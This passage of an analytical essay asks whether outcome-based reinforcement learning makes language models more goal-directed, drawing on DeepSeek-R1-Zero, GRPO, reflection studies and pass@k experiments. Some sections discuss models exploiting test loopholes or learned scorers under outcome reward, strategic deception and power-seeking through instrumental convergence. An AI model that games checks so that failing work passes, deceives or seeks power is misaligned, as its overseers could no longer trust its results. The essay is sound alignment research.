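Reinforcement learning in itself doesn't have this effect, because one can train an ordinary predictor with it. Let the model sample a token $a$ at some position in a supplied text. If $a$ matches the supplied token $y_t$, give it a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(a)$, treated as a fixed number during the update. Otherwise give it nothing. Then move on to the next position in the supplied text, whatever the model sampled. The expected update is

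$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

which is exactly the update that supervised training makes. It is a wasteful way to train, since most samples earn nothing, but the resulting predictor has no more reason to plan than any other. The equivalence also works in the other direction, since rejection fine-tuning can imitate its way to the same updates as outcome reward. A rule against reinforcement learning could therefore forbid a harmless predictor and allow a model that repeatedly imitates its own successes.

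The consequences depend on when the grade comes, what it covers and whether the model's own choices affect what happens next. Training methods differ a great deal in these respects:

| Training | What earns the grade | What the model is free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Each token, compared with a supplied text | Almost nothing |
| Process supervision | Each step of the model's own working | Which acceptable steps to take |
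| RLHF | A whole response, by how well people like it | Anything in the response that raters accept |
| Outcome reward on mathematics | The final answer | All of the working |
| Outcome reward on a long task in the world | The final result | All of the working and every action on the way |

Brandes's ranking of dangers roughly follows the table. So does the prediction that process supervision should produce less goal-directed models than outcome reward, at least when developers weight each step only by its own grade.

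RLHF fits this view less well. One commenter asked Brandes why open-ended reinforcement learning would teach a model to deceive strategically when RLHF wouldn't, since RLHF also rewards a model for what it produces. Brandes answered that planning ahead helps with complex problems but isn't much use for writing text that a user will like. That is plausible, but it partly supports the task-demands view. If both methods grade a whole response at the end, they reward the model in much the same way, and the difference Brandes points to is in the task.

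A reward can also be too sparse to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a batch of sixteen will almost never contain a success to reinforce. Outcome training therefore needs a model that has already learned a great deal from pretraining. It can strengthen and recombine that model's existing behaviors, but those behaviors limit which new ones it is likely to find.

One reader of *o1 is a bad idea* argued that this limit makes the worry irrelevant in practice. Training a system on goals that take a year or more, with no feedback on the way, would need so much time and computing power that AI systems with denser feedback would get there long before. Demski had much less sparse rewards in mind, such as rewards for completing a formal proof, winning a text-based video game or correctly predicting a piece of code's output. He treated RLHF as very dense and contrasted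 it with chess, where a program may get its only reward when the game ends. He thought o1 was "moving towards chess on this spectrum". R1's all-or-nothing reward for a correct answer supports him on this point.

The same reader pointed out that chess programs have been superhuman for many years without trying to gain power outside the game. The disagreement was about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources. In chess, those means include material and control of the centre, which are useless outside the game. Demski replied that language models have far more contact with the real world, so a comparable skill at navigating their domain might carry over to the real world. But that argument is about what a model learns to act on. A model trained only on mathematics questions would mostly find lemmas and checks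 useful, however sparse the reward.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes expects that AI that learns like the brain, through a kind of reinforcement learning nobody has invented yet, would be more like MuZero than like language models in terms of safety. MuZero is a DeepMind program that mastered board games through reinforcement learning. Byrnes considers the differences between kinds of machine learning hugely important for alignment, so the safety record of language models may be weak evidence about the safety of a system trained in another way.

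### Predictors that model agents

The argument that prediction alone does not make models goal-directed is incomplete, because people trying to achieve something wrote much of the training text. To predict the next line of a proof, a model has to represent what the mathematician is trying to show, and to predict a negotiator's next message, it has to represent what the negotiator wants. A model that can do this well can also write the proof or conduct the negotiation when prompted.

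A commenter on a post by the pseudonymous writer gwern expected a model trained by maximum likelihood on fixed data to be somewhat goal-directed, because it has to simulate goal-directed agents to predict them, but less so than a model trained by repeatedly reinforcing its own samples. Maximum likelihood mostly rewards covering all the possibilities, so it doesn't emphasise goal-directed reasoning. Repeated reinforcement makes the samples better and more goal-directed, but less varied.

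In the detour example, the imitator produces the careful solution 5% of the time, along with quick, mistaken ones. Training on outcome reward eliminates the mistaken ones. On this account, a model learns agency from prediction as one of many possible behaviors, and outcome reward makes it the default. The pretraining view is close to this one, but differs mainly in giving more of the credit to the text.

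The distinction Brandes would draw between simulating an agent and being one is harder to maintain for a model that thinks in text. If a model trained only on human solutions writes "I'll try small cases first, then look for a pattern" and then does so, it has made and carried out a plan for producing a good answer, which is what Brandes meant by agency. The model does the same amount of problem-directed search whether or not it is simulating a mathematician. Simulation might matter for standing goals, since a simulated character's aims can disappear with the prompt that produced it.

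Outcome reward may give a model standing goals in a way that training on prediction does not. The target changes between training problems, but training always reinforces passing the check. This fits Christiano's expectation that such systems would come to want reward or something correlated with it, although Alex Turner has argued that reward shapes a model's behavior without necessarily becoming its goal. The mechanism explains well why a model would search hard for an answer, but a further argument is needed to explain why it would want anything after finding one.

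### Comparing models at equal capability

Some of Brandes's readers thought the post made the wrong comparison. Outcome training makes a model better at solving problems, and better problem-solvers look more agentic, so comparing a model before and after the training can't show whether the agency comes from the reward or from the ability. One commenter, a machine-learning researcher, proposed comparing systems of equal capability instead. The commenter agreed that outcome training makes a given model riskier, and considered Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking riskier than plain Gemini 2.0 Flash, but doubted that reinforcement learning was worse "for any theoretical reason beyond 'it works better'". Between two systems with equal scores, they would prefer the one with a weaker network and more reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, because more of its reasoning would be open to inspection.

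To explain this, the commenter imagined a large and a small model learning modular addition, such as finding the remainder when 6 + 2 is divided by 5. Fine-tuning on questions and answers is enough for the large model, which learns to give the answer immediately, without showing any working. The small model can't learn the task that way, so the developer has it write out its working and rewards the whole chain of thought when the answer is correct. It then becomes as good at the task as the large model. The small model couldn't do these sums before it learned to reason step by step, so its working probably reflects how it gets the answer. One can test this by inserting plausible errors into the working and seeing whether the answers get worse.

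Brandes rejected starting from a fixed level of capability, arguing that developers should first avoid building systems that are too capable to be safe. Only then should they ask which method reaches an acceptable level with the most transparency and the least agency. If systems without open-ended reinforcement learning turn out weaker, Brandes considers that "a feature, not a bug". Brandes added that a model can write a chain of thought without outcome training, so reinforcement learning shouldn't be credited with readable reasoning. The commenter answered that models trained on web text aren't very good at long chains of reasoning. To reach the same level without outcome training, they would need a more powerful network that does more of its thinking where nobody can see it.

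Brandes's reply is reasonable as advice on what to build, but as an account of what causes agency, it does not answer the objection. If outcome training makes models agentic only by making them capable, then any other training that made them equally capable would also make them agentic, and the task-demands view is correct.

The commenter didn't go that far, and later granted that rewarding a long sequence of tokens makes a model more agentic than rewarding a few at a time. By the end, the two mostly disagreed about whether readable reasoning makes up for the extra agency.

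It is hard to hold capability fixed in practice. Brandes's earlier post gives the example of models that learn chess or Go by predicting human moves. They end up weaker than AlphaZero, which learned by trying to win and so wasn't limited by human skill. Similarly, a pure imitator may be unable to match the best outcome-trained reasoning models unless it has better solutions to copy than people have written. The obvious source of such solutions is an outcome-trained model, but an imitator that copied them would still depend on outcome reward indirectly.

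Models with equal scores can also differ in size. The large model in the commenter's example shows no visible search because it doesn't need any, and that is due to its size as much as its training. A fair comparison therefore requires models trained from the same base model, with the same limit on reasoning length and the same accuracy.

### Where the views make different predictions

In the detour example, the two views differ less than their holders tend to suggest. Outcome reward favours a check only if the check raises the chance of success, which happens more often on problems the model finds hard. Someone who holds the task-demands view can accept this whole mechanism and say that the reward merely reinforces what the problem requires. To be distinct, the training-objective view has to predict something more.

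This view mainly predicts that, among copies of a base model trained to the same accuracy on the same hard problems, those trained with outcome reward should check their work, backtrack and persist more than those trained with grades for each step or by imitating human solutions. The gap between outcome reward and step grading should be largest when each grade applies only to its own step, since the model then has the least reason to set up later steps. Distilled models are a less decisive test because they copy an outcome-trained teacher.

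This view also predicts that as outcome training continues, goal-directedness will rise more than the gain in accuracy would suggest, and habits learned on hard problems will spread to easy ones. An outcome-trained model might check 2 + 3 three times or keep trying to finish a task after the user has lost interest in it. The task-demands view doesn't predict this behavior, because easy problems don't require it.

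If the view is right, checking should also increase somewhat when the training problems are easy, provided the model still fails some of them. Zeng and colleagues saw shorter responses after training on easy questions. This counts against a crude version of the view, in which outcome reward always adds search, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because length is a poor measure of checking. The logic of the detour also implies that outcome reward should remove steps that don't help the model earn reward.

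The two views differ most clearly when a model can pass the check without solving the problem. If the tests for a program have a loophole, outcome reward reinforces exploiting it, even though solving the problem doesn't require doing so. The training-objective view therefore predicts that outcome-trained models will exploit such loopholes more than equally capable models trained to imitate honest solutions, and that closing the loopholes during training will reduce this behavior.

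The view would be hard to defend if models trained by imitation, or graded only on their individual steps, solved hard problems as well as outcome-trained models and were just as persistent, especially if none of their training text came from an outcome-trained model. It would be easier to defend if these models matched outcome-trained models in searching for answers but not in exploiting loopholes. The difficulty of the problems would then explain the search, and the reward would explain what the model treated as success.

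## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: what appeared under reward for correct answers alone

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known test of how outcome reward alone changes a language model. Both the task-demands view and the training-objective view predict that the model would come to check its work more, but the details of the run and other groups' attempts to reproduce it help show how much of that change each view explains.

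### The training run

The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base. Developers usually fine-tuned a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek's researchers skipped this step because they suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They add in *DeepSeek-R1* that human-written solutions often omit reflection and verification.

Each question came in a short template describing an assistant that first thinks through the problem and then answers, with the thinking and the answer in separate pairs of tags. The template doesn't mention checking, backtracking or alternative methods.

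A program then gave two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct final answer and one for using the tags properly. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to score answers or individual steps, because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit such scorers. The reasoning questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, but not mathematical proofs, since a program can't easily check them.

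At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps on 512 GPUs, which took about 198 hours and would have cost roughly $202,000 at rental prices, excluding pretraining.

### How GRPO uses sixteen attempts

In GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, an attempt's weight is its advantage. If the $G$ attempts at a question earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

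$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. If all 16 attempts also get the format reward, every total rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change.

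| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, as in the 17 × 24 example. In a correct solution, the update therefore applies +1.73 to a mistaken step as well as to the check that revealed the mistake.

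The full objective multiplies each advantage by $\rho_i$, the probability of the attempt under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that wrote it:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

The correctness of an answer affects the objective only through $A_i$. The clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. The last term, the KL penalty, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

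If none of the 16 attempts is correct, the accuracy reward gives no training signal. The KL penalty still affects the model, as does the format reward if some attempts used the tags and others didn't. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on problems their model never solved. The reward stayed at zero, and the KL penalty alone made the shortest responses collapse in length.

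The base model's ability therefore matters a great deal. Before this training, DeepSeek's base model solved 2024 AIME problems 15.6% of the time on average. For a problem it solves at that rate, a group of 16 attempts has about a 93% chance of containing at least one success. At a 1% success rate, the chance is only about 15%.

### What changed during training

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem several times and only its most common answer was scored. DeepSeek also tracked accuracy on MATH, whose problems are rated by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 reached 90–95% early in training and stayed there, while accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%.

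R1-Zero's answers also became much longer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the same 500 MATH questions to the base model and to R1-Zero. Correct answers averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero.

To measure reflection, DeepSeek asked three experts for words that signal it and counted how often the model used them. The count rose five- to sevenfold during training, which is weak evidence that R1-Zero spent a larger share of its reasoning on reflection, though it clearly reflected more in total. The final list has ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". It also includes "but" and "however", which are common in all kinds of writing. If the count is per response, length alone could explain most of the rise, since R1-Zero's answers to Liu and colleagues' questions were about eight times as long as the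 base model's.

The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In an example DeepSeek's researchers published, a partly trained version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. After squaring both sides twice, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the beginning. The researchers called this an aha moment for themselves as well.

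But the spikes came at about the time that DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, at step 8,200. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a significant jump in accuracy and response length to this change. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no reward for correctness, so the old limit penalised long searches even when they were on the right track. Under the new limit, going back to the beginning was more likely to lead to a rewarded answer. The model still developed the habit by itself, but the timing may have more to do with the higher limit than with a sudden insight.

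The timing also matters for the task-demands view. R1-Zero had mastered the easier levels of MATH long before "wait" became common, so those problems evidently didn't require that form of reflection. Its accuracy improved most on the hardest level, as one would expect if longer searches help mainly with hard problems, but that level also had the most room for improvement.

### Effort and difficulty in a trained model

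DeepSeek tested R1, the later model, on 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them and wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average. Token counts ranged from under 7,000 on simple problems to over 18,000 on the hardest. For this comparison, DeepSeek measured each problem's difficulty by R1's success rate and counted the tokens R1 used to reach correct answers.

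These figures are good evidence that difficulty shapes behaviour within a single trained model. R1's brevity on trivial sums such as 1 + 1 is weaker evidence. Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on a few thousand example traces and had another model write short ones for simple arithmetic, so R1 could copy the short answers. DeepSeek also chose traces that included reflection and verification. R1-Zero is a cleaner case because it saw no such examples after pretraining.

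In Liu and colleagues' measurements, R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters, about 1.7 times as long as its correct ones, and the ratio was about the same for the base model. Wrong answers come more often from hard questions, so the ratio is a rough indicator of whether a model writes more on harder questions. It suggests that training lengthened correct and wrong answers by about the same factor, and that the base model already tended to write more on harder questions.

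Answers don't always get longer as problems get harder. In *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026), they were longest for problems of medium difficulty, and the researchers describe the shorter answers to the hardest problems as overconfidence. This is consistent with the task-demands view, which is only that a model must search to solve hard problems, since a model can also give up too early and fail.

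The view explains unnecessary effort less well. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that each problem has a range of reasoning lengths at which R1 does best, and that its accuracy drops substantially beyond that range. R1 often returns to ways of setting up the problem that it has already examined, which they call rumination. Limiting its tokens greatly reduced computation with little loss of accuracy. They also gave R1 sentences that people find hard to parse. It reasoned for longer about these than about simple control sentences, as a human reader might, but it also repeated itself at length on some of the simple ones.

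Neither of R1-Zero's rewards, one for correctness and one for format, penalized length. An unnecessary check didn't reduce the model's reward unless it led to a wrong answer or used up the available tokens, so the model had little incentive to drop it. *REA-RL* (2025) added a reward for shorter answers. Reflective words then became far less common on easy problems but persisted on hard ones, where the model needed reflection to earn the accuracy reward.

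This is some of the better evidence for the task-demands view, because the model kept reflecting on hard problems even when doing so reduced its reward. But it also supports part of the training-objective view, because reflection on easy problems depended on a reward that didn't discourage it, and a small change to that reward removed most of this reflection.

### Whether longer answers and reflection help

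Training can lengthen a model's answers for reasons that have nothing to do with solving problems. Partly for this reason, several groups have questioned whether a simultaneous rise in accuracy and answer length shows that a model improved by thinking for longer.

Liu and colleagues found one such reason in GRPO, which in its usual form divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens in that attempt. If a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a weight of −0.00058 when the attempt is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.000058 when it is 10,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long failures less strongly than short ones, and wrong answers tend to get longer. It also reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same pattern, with responses getting shorter on problems the model can solve and longer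 on those it can't.

Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and answers at first grew longer as rewards rose. With GRPO, answers kept growing after rewards began to rise more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

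It isn't clear how much of this applies to R1-Zero, because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* shows no division by length. The bias also can't explain all the growth seen elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues used a version of GRPO that weights every token in a group of attempts equally, however long the attempt, and responses still grew longer in nine of their ten models.

Fatemi and colleagues found a similar effect in PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained a small reasoning model on only four olympiad problems, none of which it had ever solved. It didn't solve any during training either, so every attempt received the same penalty, yet its responses grew longer. By their analysis, with the usual settings, the average loss from a failed attempt shrinks roughly in proportion to the attempt's length, so a longer failure counts as an improvement. Longer responses alone therefore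 don't show that a model is learning to work harder on hard problems.

Reflection bears more directly than length on the task-demands view. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of a set of MATH questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected. On nearly half of the questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that changes of approach partway through a trace were rare and were generally associated with lower accuracy, both early and late in training.

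A similar result holds for length. Fatemi and colleagues found that on the 2024 AIME, one of the distilled R1 models averaged 6,953 tokens when it was right and 14,576 when it was wrong. Part of this difference is because hard questions produce both long answers and wrong ones, but *Re²* (2026) reports that even among responses to the same problem, shorter ones tend to be more accurate.

None of these comparisons shows that reflection does harm. A model is more likely to change its approach after a bad start, so attempts that include reflection may fail more often even if reflection helps. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to start from the same unfinished attempts and compare the results when the model is made to reflect with the results when it is made to carry on.

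Some evidence also suggests that reflection helps. In *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), a model that wrote in this self-questioning style did so more often as problems got harder, and was less likely to repeat itself on complex ones. *First Try Matters*, which found that most reflections leave the answer unchanged, also reports that models fine-tuned on traces with more reflections became more accurate, even when the total amount of training text was the same. A model may therefore learn something from reflection even if reflection seldom corrects an answer. Liu and colleagues likewise allow that it might have helped R1-Zero explore during training.

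These results mean that R1-Zero learned less useful search than its longer answers and its use of words like "wait" suggest. Counts of actual behaviour are more convincing. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o read the responses and found that verification and backtracking in Mistral-Small-24B rose from almost none to about 50% on a benchmark of olympiad problems. In one case, the trained model substituted its first solution back into the original expression, found that it failed and tried another, which was correct. The original model had made no such check. This is problem-directed search, and it appeared under a reward for correct answers alone.

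### The same reward on easier and harder problems

The task-demands view also predicts that outcome reward will produce less search when the training problems are easier. Zeng and colleagues saw shorter responses after training on easy questions, which fits this prediction, but length doesn't show whether the model checked its work less.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines how problem difficulty affects this kind of training, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The researchers sorted problems by how often a base model solved them in eight attempts, then trained copies of the model on each group with the same right-or-wrong reward. Medium problems helped most, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training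 on the full set.

They also examined the model's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder, which separates them into features, many of them interpretable. Training on easy problems strengthened features associated with direct answers and basic computation, and weakened those associated with deliberation. Training on medium problems strengthened features associated with both computation and multi-step reasoning. The reward was the same throughout, so the difference came from the problems. This counts against the idea that outcome reward alone makes a model more deliberate.

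Harder problems don't always produce more search. Outcome reward reinforces whatever happened to work, and on a problem far beyond the model's ability, that may well be a lucky guess. In one geometry problem that needed several steps, the model wrote the answer, 40, with no working and received the full reward. GRPO makes this worse because it gives a single success among 16 attempts an advantage of +3.87, as the table above shows. When the researchers trained copies of the model on one problem at a time, some of the hard problems improved its results on other questions, but many made them sharply worse.

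Liu and colleagues found that some models can get better at hard problems by training only on easy ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on several sets of questions with different prompt templates. With the template that suited the model, training on the school word problems of GSM8K gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. With a template that didn't suit it, narrow sets of questions led to worse results. They concluded that training on easy questions had reinforced correct reasoning that the model was already capable of. The improvement is a problem for the simplest version of the task-demands view, because the model didn't train on hard problems. But they measured accuracy here, and the gain may have had little to do with checking or persistence.

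*One RL to See Them All* (2025) varied the kind of task as well as its difficulty, training a single model on several visual tasks in the same run. The model's responses became longer and more reflective on mathematics and puzzles, while reflection stayed near zero on object detection. Training seems to have increased reflection only on tasks with intermediate results that could be wrong, and locating a dog in a photograph involves few or none of these.

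### Enough for this base model

Supporters of the task-demands view can point out that nobody rewarded R1-Zero for checking or backtracking, yet both increased as it learned to solve difficult problems. Later experiments suggest that this effect depends on the kind of problem. Supporters of the training-objective view can reply that the AIME problems were just as hard before training, when the base model reflected on them much less. The difficulty of the problems led to this much searching only after outcome reward had reinforced the searches that succeeded.

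Defenders of the task-demands view can reply that the base model also failed most of those problems. On their view, difficulty leads to search only in models that succeed. The R1-Zero results can't settle the matter, because the model's accuracy and its searching improved together under a single objective.

The result also depended on the base model. DeepSeek first tried the same kind of training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The training worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Zeng and colleagues improved the accuracy of models as small as half a billion parameters, and DeepSeek later succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model that had specialised in mathematics. What the model learned in pretraining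 also matters, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base had seen a good deal of reasoning text.

Reflective language can also increase when the reward ignores correctness. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes a model rewarded only for the format and length of its answers. The model began to use many more reflective words, especially on hard problems, and did better on MATH questions at every difficulty level than a model rewarded for correctness. A reward for length may encourage filler, and the paper warns that models can switch approach so often that they fail. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that only a reward for correct answers could have produced the reflective language seen in R1-Zero.

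R1-Zero shows that outcome reward can be enough to make a capable base model search, without any examples of searching after pretraining. It doesn't show that outcome reward is necessary, because DeepSeek didn't train the same model to the same ability any other way.

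## The view that pretraining already supplies the behaviour, and the evidence from base models

Base models learn from text in which people try things, fail and try again. Students post broken proofs on forums and other users repair them. Programmers describe a bug, a fix that didn't work and another that did. On the pretraining view, a network that predicts such text well enough can also do what its writers did, including checking a result or giving up on a bad approach. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, on this view, turns a base model into a reasoning model mainly by making these behaviours more frequent.

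Some people who hold this view think the choice between next-token prediction and reinforcement learning hardly matters for agency. They expect a predictor to behave like an agent if it has enough parameters, enough computing power and enough text by agents, but not if any of these is missing. For example, a huge network trained on randomly generated strings of words would reproduce only the statistics of the generator, and a tiny network trained on human text might learn only to predict the letter "e".

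A predictor can steer by imitation, which answers Brandes's argument that prediction gives a model no reason to steer. As in the detour example, the reward may still make a rare check routine. But if the behaviour comes from pretraining, training with the same reward and problems should make one base model search and leave another largely unchanged. Changing the text a base model learned from should also change the result.

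### Two base models and a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave the same outcome training on the game Countdown to two base models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to hit a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game takes a lot of searching but little mathematical knowledge, so differences in what the models know about mathematics matter less.

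Training lasted 250 steps, with four attempts at each problem. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for correct formatting. Both models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy climbed, reaching about 60% by the end. Llama reached only about 30%.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' responses, all of them forms of problem-directed search:

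| Behaviour | What the model does | An example with the numbers above |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Compares a result with what the problem requires | Notices that 30 + 4 is 34, not 32 |
| Backtracking | Drops an approach that has failed and tries another | Gives up on 30 + 4 and starts from 30 − 25 |
| Subgoal setting | Aims for an intermediate result | Looks for a way to make 8 |
| Backward chaining | Works back from the target | Notices that 32 is 8 × 4, so the other numbers must make 8 |

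Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama. During training, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama did little of either. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of these behaviours than the small Llama, though it rarely backtracked. It showed less of each than the small Qwen, so greater size didn't make up for whatever Qwen had learned in pretraining.

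Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts and listed one after another until one worked, so it was still searching but used fewer of the phrases that signal a search.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that these behaviours caused Qwen's success. Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave Llama the behaviours directly. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown games using only specified behaviours, fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of the resulting solutions (a step they call "priming"), and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

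| What Llama imitated first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Solutions with backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | Large gains, with the best runs matching or exceeding Qwen's |
| Solutions with all four behaviours but a wrong final answer | The same as with correct answers |
| Empty chains of thought, or chains padded with placeholder tokens | About 30–35% |

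Examples with wrong answers prepared Llama to benefit from the reward just as well as examples with right answers did. In the examples with wrong answers, a solver tries, checks and abandons combinations before arriving at the wrong number. Padding the chain of thought without any searching didn't help, so the gains didn't come from longer responses alone.

Reinforcement learning also had its own effect on the model that had imitated all four behaviours, strengthening verification and backtracking but weakening subgoal setting and backward chaining. When the examples instead paired subgoal setting or backward chaining with backtracking alone, the paired behaviour survived, so whether a behaviour lasted depended partly on which others the model had available.

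Priming differs from pretraining because its examples came from another model and all concerned the game itself. In another experiment, the researchers searched 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent even in these. They then built two small training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that contained the four behaviours and one from documents that mostly didn't. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets in the same format of question, thoughts and answer. After further pretraining on the first set, Llama improved at Countdown about as much as Qwen had, but it improved little after further pretraining on the second.

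This is the best evidence for the pretraining view, because the starting model, the reward and the game were the same and only the text differed. Less than a millionth of the amount of text that DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from was enough. But the larger Qwen model was instructed to include the behaviours when it rewrote the first set, so that set may show searching more clearly than ordinary web pages do. The runs were also short. In a longer run, Llama might have backtracked by chance, and the reward would have reinforced it whenever it led to a correct answer.

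### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or selects it

If pretraining supplies the behaviour, outcome training should mostly make models more likely to produce solutions that they could already produce. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. For a single problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

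$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After outcome training it solves A 80% of the time but never solves B.

| Attempts ($k$) | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 76% | 4% | 40% | 50% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 15% | 57% | 50% |
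| 128 | 100% | 72% | 86% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it somewhere between 4 and 16 attempts. This is probably because training concentrated the model's attempts on solutions it already found fairly often, and made it lose some rarer ones. If training had instead taught the model a method for solving problems that were out of its reach, the trained model should have kept its lead however many attempts the base model got.

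In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found such crossings on every benchmark and in every model family they tested. Zeng and colleagues had released many of the trained models. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In a training run by Yue, Chen and colleagues, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell during training.

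With so many attempts, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for AIME problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved seven of these. At least one attempt contained valid reasoning for five of the seven, and one other case was ambiguous. They saw the same crossing in programming, where a wrong program almost never passes every test by luck, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

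For the hardest AIME problems, the researchers picked out correct solutions by hand from 2,048 attempts by a base model, and these tended to be long and reflective. A model without any outcome training could therefore produce the kind of search that R1-Zero is known for, though only rarely.

To find out whether the trained model's solutions were new, Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable they were to the base model. They used perplexity, which for a response of $T$ tokens is

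$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the base model gave each token, on average, a probability of one half. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they looked like things the base model was likely to write. But this test is weaker evidence than the crossing curves, because it covered only two problems and because an average can hide a few very unlikely choices. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens contains five crucial choices, to each of which the base model gives a probability of one in a thousand. The base model would almost never make all five, yet together they raise the perplexity by only about 3.5%.

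Another way to test for selection is to train a model with a reward that carries no information about correctness. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* did this, and accuracy improved. The model couldn't have learned from this reward which steps were valid, so the gains must have come from an ability it already had.

### Why selection can still matter

Critics could accept all of this and still object that pass@k doesn't measure reliability, which is what an agent needs most. It counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which assumes that someone else can recognise the correct one. A model working alone has no such help. It could choose its most common answer, but that helps only if the right answer is already common. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that using this method with 64 GPT-4o answers to each 2024 AIME problem raised accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

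Soares's argument from obstacles also depends on reliability. A model that recovers from an obstacle only half the time will almost never finish a long task. If the same recovery becomes nearly certain, the model will finish often, even though it has gained no new behaviour. In the behaviourist sense, it has gone from barely wanting the outcome to clearly wanting it. Outcome training could therefore be responsible for most of this kind of agency even if it only makes existing habits more frequent.

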